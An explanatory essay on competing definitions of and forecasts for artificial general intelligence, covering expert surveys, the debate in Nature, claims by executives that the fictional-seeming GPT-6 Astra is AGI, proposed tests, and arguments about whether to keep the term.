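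Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point out that the questions differed in more than the definition. The second group first estimated when machines could take over several specific occupations, and only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Thinking about a surgeon's whole working day may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. If so, the survey measures the effect of the whole presentation, not only the definition.

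In the year before the survey, which included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Both changes are smaller than the 69-year difference that the choice of question made within that survey.

| Source | What has to happen | Who decides | Forecast |
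|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes four tests within reach of most graduates | The site, from a demonstration or the developers' statement | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | One system passes four harder tests, including assembling a model car | The site, or the question's author and two experts | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | A majority of its expert panel | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
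| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | Nobody | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Unaided machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | Nobody | 2116 |

The two forecasts of 2047 in the table don't show agreement, because they were for different questions. In 2026, the superforecasters gave that year for desk work, assuming AGI arrives this century. In 2023, the AI researchers gave it for every task, including manual ones, without that assumption.

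### What precision costs

A judge can decide whether a system meets a criterion if the criterion specifies the tasks, the pass mark and the test conditions. It must also specify who will run the test, or a capable system may go unrecognised for years, as could happen with the Montezuma's Revenge test. Finally, it needs a rule for handling problems with the test itself, such as a prize closing or an answer key turning out to be wrong.

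Each of these details makes a ruling easier but moves the criterion further from what people meant by AGI. Assembling the model Ferrari is meant to test whether a robot can carry out unfamiliar instructions by hand, and it is good evidence of that ability only as long as developers don't train the robot on that kind of kit. They have more reason to do so when more depends on the verdict. A looser criterion, such as outperforming professionals at every desk job, is harder to game and closer to the original idea, but someone has to decide case by case, and people with a stake in the result will argue about who that should be.

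How precise a definition of AGI needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do. An odd resolution on a forecasting site at worst annoys some forecasters and distorts the record of who predicts well. For a contract worth billions, it seems better to have both published tests that a system must pass and a panel that can refuse to verify AGI if the system passed because of a fault in the tests. Metaculus's stronger question includes a demonstration and an expert vote, but the vote can replace the demonstration rather than check it. The panel of October 2025 could have checked test results in this way if the companies had published any tests for it to apply.

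## Claims that AGI has arrived, and the case for dropping the term

Researchers and executives have announced the arrival of AGI several times since 2023, but nobody with the authority to rule on the question has declared that it exists. Every claim that AGI has arrived relies on a definition, whether or not the speaker gives one.

### Two claims about the models of 2023

In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They used AGI to mean a system with broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, at or above the human level. They wrote many of their own tasks because GPT-4 might have seen the standard benchmarks in training. In one, the model had to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It suggested laying the eggs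 on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top.

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. It fell short of their own definition because it planned poorly and could not learn from experience. Morris and colleagues rightly distinguish this conclusion from the stronger claim that language models already were AGI.

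In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the stronger claim, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, although these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They predicted that people would one day recognise these models as the first true examples of AGI, just as people now recognise the 1945 machine ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

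Their definition is about breadth, particularly on tasks that nobody trained the models to do. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much wider abilities. To predict the next word of a recipe, a proof or a quarrel, a model needs some knowledge of cooking, mathematics and people. In humans, brain damage can destroy language but leave chess and arithmetic intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate abilities so cleanly, and that they can now use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

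The comparison with ENIAC gives the claim only limited support. With enough time and memory, ENIAC could have carried out any calculation that a modern computer can, so its successors mainly added speed and memory. Nobody has shown anything similar for the chatbots of 2023, which could not have remembered the previous day's conversation even with more time.

Marcus (2023) responded within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He compared the essay to earlier false alarms, including one the previous month, when Altman announced, perhaps as a joke, that "AGI has been achieved internally" and retracted it a few hours later.

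### The argument in Nature

In February 2026, *Nature* published an invited commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They start from an informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson writes in an account for the University of California that they look for breadth across subjects and depth in each.

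Roughly, the argument is that individual people have general intelligence, although no one is good at everything and everyone makes mistakes. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. If we treat machines the same way, the best language models have already given us more evidence than we would ask of a person, so by this argument they have general intelligence too.

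Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, at the level of the Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal in an international olympiad and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that current models have reached the first two, and they don't require the third because hardly any people reach it.

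Readers of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, objected to several steps in the argument. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejected treating people and machines alike when judging intelligence. In a grocery shop, he says, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit. He argues that asking for more evidence from a machine trained to produce human-sounding text is likewise a use of all the information we have, not bias.

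This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it doesn't settle how much more evidence a machine must provide. Someone suspicious of an apple can cut it open or plant a seed. Maudlin holds that output alone would never be enough, because an enormous table of stored answers could produce the same output. DeepMind's frameworks also face this objection.

Daniel Story, another reader, noticed that Chen and his co-authors apply their definition inconsistently in the commentary. They define AGI by what humans can do, yet they accuse critics of human-centred bias for requiring one of those things, the control of a body. They point out that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not diminish his intelligence. Story answers that the alien might be intelligent and still not be an AGI by their original definition.

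Memory also separates having general intelligence from being able to do nearly all human tasks. David Duffy compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that can leave people unable to form new memories. He would still call such a patient generally intelligent, and most people would probably agree. But the patient doesn't meet the standard of doing almost everything that other people can, and would fail at most jobs within a day. A model with no lasting memory could therefore count as generally intelligent under the commentary's argument about individual people, but not under the commentary's opening definition.

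*Turing cycles (2026)*, a blog post, makes a related complaint that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Every healthy adult has general intelligence, but "AGI" now brings expectations of a machine that can replace staff or transform an economy, and nothing in the argument from ordinary human intelligence supports those expectations.

The commentary also says that learning slowly doesn't make anyone less intelligent, because a chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed a single year. The two may be equally good at chess, but under Chollet's definition the slower learner is less intelligent, so anyone who accepts that definition will reject the argument. Will Conner makes the same kind of objection on behalf of those who think that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. Chen and his co-authors accept that models start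 nothing on their own, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked.

### The reply from Marcus and his colleagues

*Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the long version of a response they published in Nature. They mainly object that strong results on known tasks are poor evidence of general intelligence. Systems have passed versions of the Turing test by fooling inexperienced judges. One such chatbot, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine so that judges would forgive its odd answers. They also point to the problem of developers training models for the test.

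They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason about people. In a more recent study, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment when the evidence was thin, while the models gave confident answers even when the material mentioned the uncertainty.

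The news study is strong evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't show that testers have to look inside a system. Overconfidence is behaviour, and the researchers found it by asking for more than the final rating. A test of metacognition, such as those DeepMind wants, would also detect it.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that few companies see significant returns. Productivity and returns depend on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what it can do, so the gains could stay small for years after a machine became generally intelligent.

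### Nvidia's chief executive and the billion-dollar company

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said twice in one year that AGI has arrived. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and asked Huang how far away it was. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

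Huang's claim depends largely on how he read the question. When pressed on whether an AI could run such a company, he said, "It's possible. You said billion, and you didn't say forever", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. He was thinking of an AI agent that creates a social app that millions of people use briefly. He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were "zero percent", according to Geo News (2026).

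Success of this kind might need very little ability, because a great many agents can try. Suppose that each has one chance in 10,000 of producing a hit worth a billion dollars. If 100,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^100,000 ≈ 99.995%,

and about ten of them should succeed. So an AI "can" build a billion-dollar company in Huang's sense even if any particular agent almost always fails. A definition that asked for a company that lasted ten years, or for success in half of all attempts, would be much harder to meet. By that standard most human founders would fail as well.

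On 6 September, three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Huang posted "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition this time, and the post is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim, since AGI could not have arrived with Astra if he had already seen it in March. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Huang is also not a neutral judge, because he is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that OpenAI uses.

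### What Brockman said about Astra

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a press briefing for the launch that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He thought people might look back and date the arrival of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model.

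TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes Brockman's plainest statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there". He seems to have said it at the briefing, because The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cites the Washington Post for nearly the same words, spoken to reporters. AGI Society instead cites Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, but the words are not in that transcript. Brockman was more cautious in that interview, saying that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would "cross most people's AGI threshold".

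He did not define AGI in either place, but his remarks suggest two possible definitions. One is the ability to use a computer. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman saw this as the possible start of the AGI era, because a model that can work a screen, a mouse and a keyboard can use any program without special software to connect them. The difficulty is reliability. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, so it missed more than a quarter of the available credit.

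The other possible definition is about learning. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI would need to learn continuously, Brockman replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stores what it learns in its network or in a file of notes. His view is close to the position that testers should judge the whole system, and it could become a criterion if someone specified how much a system must learn and how long it must remember what it learned.

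The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His argument is decisive if AGI must do everything people can do, as Hassabis holds, because a single failure would then disqualify Astra. It is much weaker against the Charter's definition, which requires only most paid work, because a system could meet that standard and still fail at some things an eight-year-old can do.

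Goertzel has tried Astra and told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do on his own, and that it still lacks a creative spark. Bach objects to how much text current models need. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to reason better.

### The tests that Astra took, and those it did not

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it collected many and looked for evidence on each. Some of the best-known ask for one demanding achievement instead of a set of scores:

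| Test | What the machine must do | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in a written conversation | From earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers cannot account for | From earlier GPT models |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Would need a robot |
| Robot student test | Enrol at a university and earn a degree | Would need a robot |
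| Marcus and Brundage's list | Complete at least eight of ten tasks | Related results only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | Tested directly by ARC Prize |

The strongest evidence on the imitation game comes from GPT-4.5. In March 2025, researchers in San Diego had judges hold two written conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then pick the human. The judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who uses slang, but only 36% of the time without those instructions. Astra could probably do as well, but GPT-4.5's result can't establish that, because Astra might refuse to pretend or give itself away by knowing too much.

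The Lovelace test, proposed by Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci in 2001, was hard to pass when people wrote programs line by line, because a programmer could usually trace an output back to the code. The designers of a neural network can't explain most of its outputs that way. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature commentary, says that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building capable models. Almost anything a language model writes, including its mistakes, would therefore pass the test if it were taken literally.

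Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, agreed on the ten tasks for their bet at the end of 2024. Like the five tasks Marcus had suggested earlier, the list includes understanding a film and writing long programs without a bug. It also includes learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases and converting proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. Three tasks require exceptional work: a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system must do eight of the ten tasks to pass, so it would have to do at least one of these three, which very few people ever do.

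Astra has results that resemble two of the tasks. It played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 well, but these are small grid puzzles, far from the "almost any" video game that the task requires. OpenAI also used it to formalise and check a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but the task requires doing this for arbitrary proofs. After the launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

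The Navier–Stokes proof came from a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, and mathematicians had yet to confirm the proof. AGI Society uses this case to point out that a claim about Astra needs evidence about Astra, even if the same company has one model that writes a proof, another that passes for a person and a third that wins at chess.

Many of the other results come from OpenAI, and they are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.2%, even with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. Most people would score close to zero on both. Astra therefore has rare expertise, but these results do not show whether it has the common abilities Walsh has in mind.

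### Moving the goalposts in both directions

Supporters and critics of these claims accuse each other of changing the definition. Musser writes that AI researchers used to keep people and machines apart by redrawing the line between them after every advance, from chess to chatbots, but that the leading companies are now trying to erase it. Chen and his co-authors think critics confuse general intelligence with superintelligence when they demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think supporters have changed the meaning by replacing flexible competence with benchmark results or economic value.

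The history partly supports both sides. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition required a system to learn to solve problems it knew nothing about, so a high score on familiar tasks would not have satisfied it. But economic definitions are as old as the term, since Gubrud's original definition was about jobs. The standard has dropped most clearly on physical tasks, which most companies now leave out.

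Raising a standard can be fair. When a program passes a test through a trick, researchers learn that the test didn't measure what they thought, which is a good reason to replace it. The chatbot Eugene Goostman revealed this problem with tests that rely on short conversations with untrained judges. A replacement is suspicious only if its sole merit is that machines haven't passed it yet.

One simple check on a new requirement is whether an ordinary adult would meet it. Walsh's passes, since adults can do what eight-year-olds can. Bach's complaint about learning also passes, because people learn from far less text than a language model does. Researchers were also asking for efficient learning long before Astra. The three prize-winning tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list fail. Goertzel's remark that Astra does nothing he couldn't do fails too, if he means it as an objection to calling Astra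 AGI, because matching a leading AI researcher at everything he can do would be well above the human average. His point about creativity is a better objection, although it needs a test.

Forrester, a consultancy, accuses critics of pushing AGI towards superintelligence and declares that "competent AGI" is here. It says it wrote down its criteria of self-learning, collaboration and tool-building in August 2025, whereas Huang and Brockman wrote none down. But its first stage requires only that a system act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". The founders of the field called such a program narrow AI, so Forrester has avoided raising the standard by dropping the requirement of generality. By Forrester's own account, Astra's learning also ends with each session, and collaboration is the weakest of its three abilities.

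### The case against any single threshold

Some researchers think that no choice of definition would solve these problems. LeCun objects to the word "general". In December 2025 he argued in an exchange with Hassabis on X that human intelligence is highly specialised, and supported this with a calculation about sight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each one is either on or off, the number of possible images is

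2^(1,000,000) ≈ 10^301,030.

If a visual task assigns a yes or no to each of 10^301,030 possible images, there are 2^(10^301,030) possible tasks. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each connection, describing the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there can be at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. Together, these brains could perform only a vanishingly small share of the possible tasks.

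Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun accepted that a person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything, but pointed out that this would be hopelessly slow for most problems.

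LeCun's calculation is correct, but almost all the tasks it counts are useless. They assign answers to images without any pattern, and no animal or machine would need to learn one. People may still be very general on tasks with some regularity. The argument is therefore a good reason to say "human-level" instead of "general", as LeCun prefers, but it does not show that human-level AI is a meaningless goal. Defining the human level still requires deciding which humans and which tasks to count.

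The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that a system might meet some definition of AGI but deny that much would follow. Their *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first use changed strategy at once and left no doubt that the technology worked. They argue that no comparable event will mark AGI. AI affects the economy only after companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and dealt with the law, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Meeting a definition of AGI based on capability therefore doesn't show when these effects will come, and a definition based on the effects can be applied only in retrospect.

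The launch of Astra fits this account so far. Siegler complained that Brockman's announcement made it sound as if the world would change overnight, when it plainly would not. But a delay between a capability and its effects is also a reason to mark when the capability arrives. Governments that wait for mass unemployment before preparing for it will miss the period when preparation is easiest. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against treating AGI as an emergency on a particular date than against using it as an early warning.

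Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the broadest case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They describe six "traps", the first of which is an illusion of consensus, in which researchers who use the same word assume they share a goal. Another is that vague goals encourage bad science, because nobody can say what result would count against them. Researchers also fall into a trap when they treat the choice of goal as purely technical, although it depends on what a society values. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, makes this criticism of the Charter. She says its definition puts economic output above care, responsibility and ethical judgement.

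The remaining traps concern how the field chooses its goals. A goal may become popular through money or luck rather than merit, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call a goal lottery. Researchers may also use "generality" to put off deciding what a system is for, and they may shut out people whose expertise or experience would have led to different goals. The paper recommends specific goals, a variety of approaches and a wider group of participants. For instance, a hospital project might aim to detect one cancer earlier, and everyone involved could tell whether it succeeded.

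The two positions can lead to different verdicts on Astra. Johnson does not believe that it is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. But without such a definition, no one can confidently say that it isn't AGI either. It would be more consistent to conclude that the question has no answer until someone specifies which definition of AGI they mean.

### Reasons to keep the word

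The usual defence is that a vague boundary can still mark a real difference. No exact minute separates evening from night, but midnight is clearly night. In the Nature commentary, Chen and his co-authors accept that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but argue that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as that a human being has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

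This answers the complaint that any cut-off is arbitrary, but not the one about false consensus. Whether it is night depends only on the amount of light, so people who disagree at dusk still agree on what would settle the question. People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI may be measuring different things. Someone who looks at its mathematics may conclude that it clearly is AGI, while someone who looks at its lasting memory may conclude that it clearly isn't.

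"Healthy" may be a better comparison. A person can have a strong heart and poor eyesight, and no formula combines the two into one verdict, yet the word is useful in conversation. Doctors prescribe treatment based on blood pressure, an eye test or a scan, each with its own threshold, rather than on whether someone is "healthy". AGI could likewise be a name for a general direction that nobody uses to make decisions.

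The launch of Astra shows this division in practice. OpenAI's president said that the AGI era had begun, but nothing in the terms of the release depended on that statement. The company had also found that Astra could reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules, meaning that a model may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. This threshold did affect the release, because it specified both an ability and a response. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

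Specific thresholds have their own weakness, because somebody has to think of them in advance. A system that was only fairly good at everything might cross none of them and still be able to take over the work of whole departments, since it would no longer need people to fill the gaps between its skills. Lawmakers need a way to discuss that possibility, which a list of separate dangers does not provide.

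Dropping the word would not remove the vagueness either, because the usual replacement, superintelligence, is no better defined. Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, but critics would have to start again with each new name. Keeping "AGI" at least lets people compare a company's latest claim with what it promised in 2018. A law or contract is safer if it defines AGI by the tests, or states the tests without using the word, as OpenAI and Microsoft did when they replaced AGI with dates.
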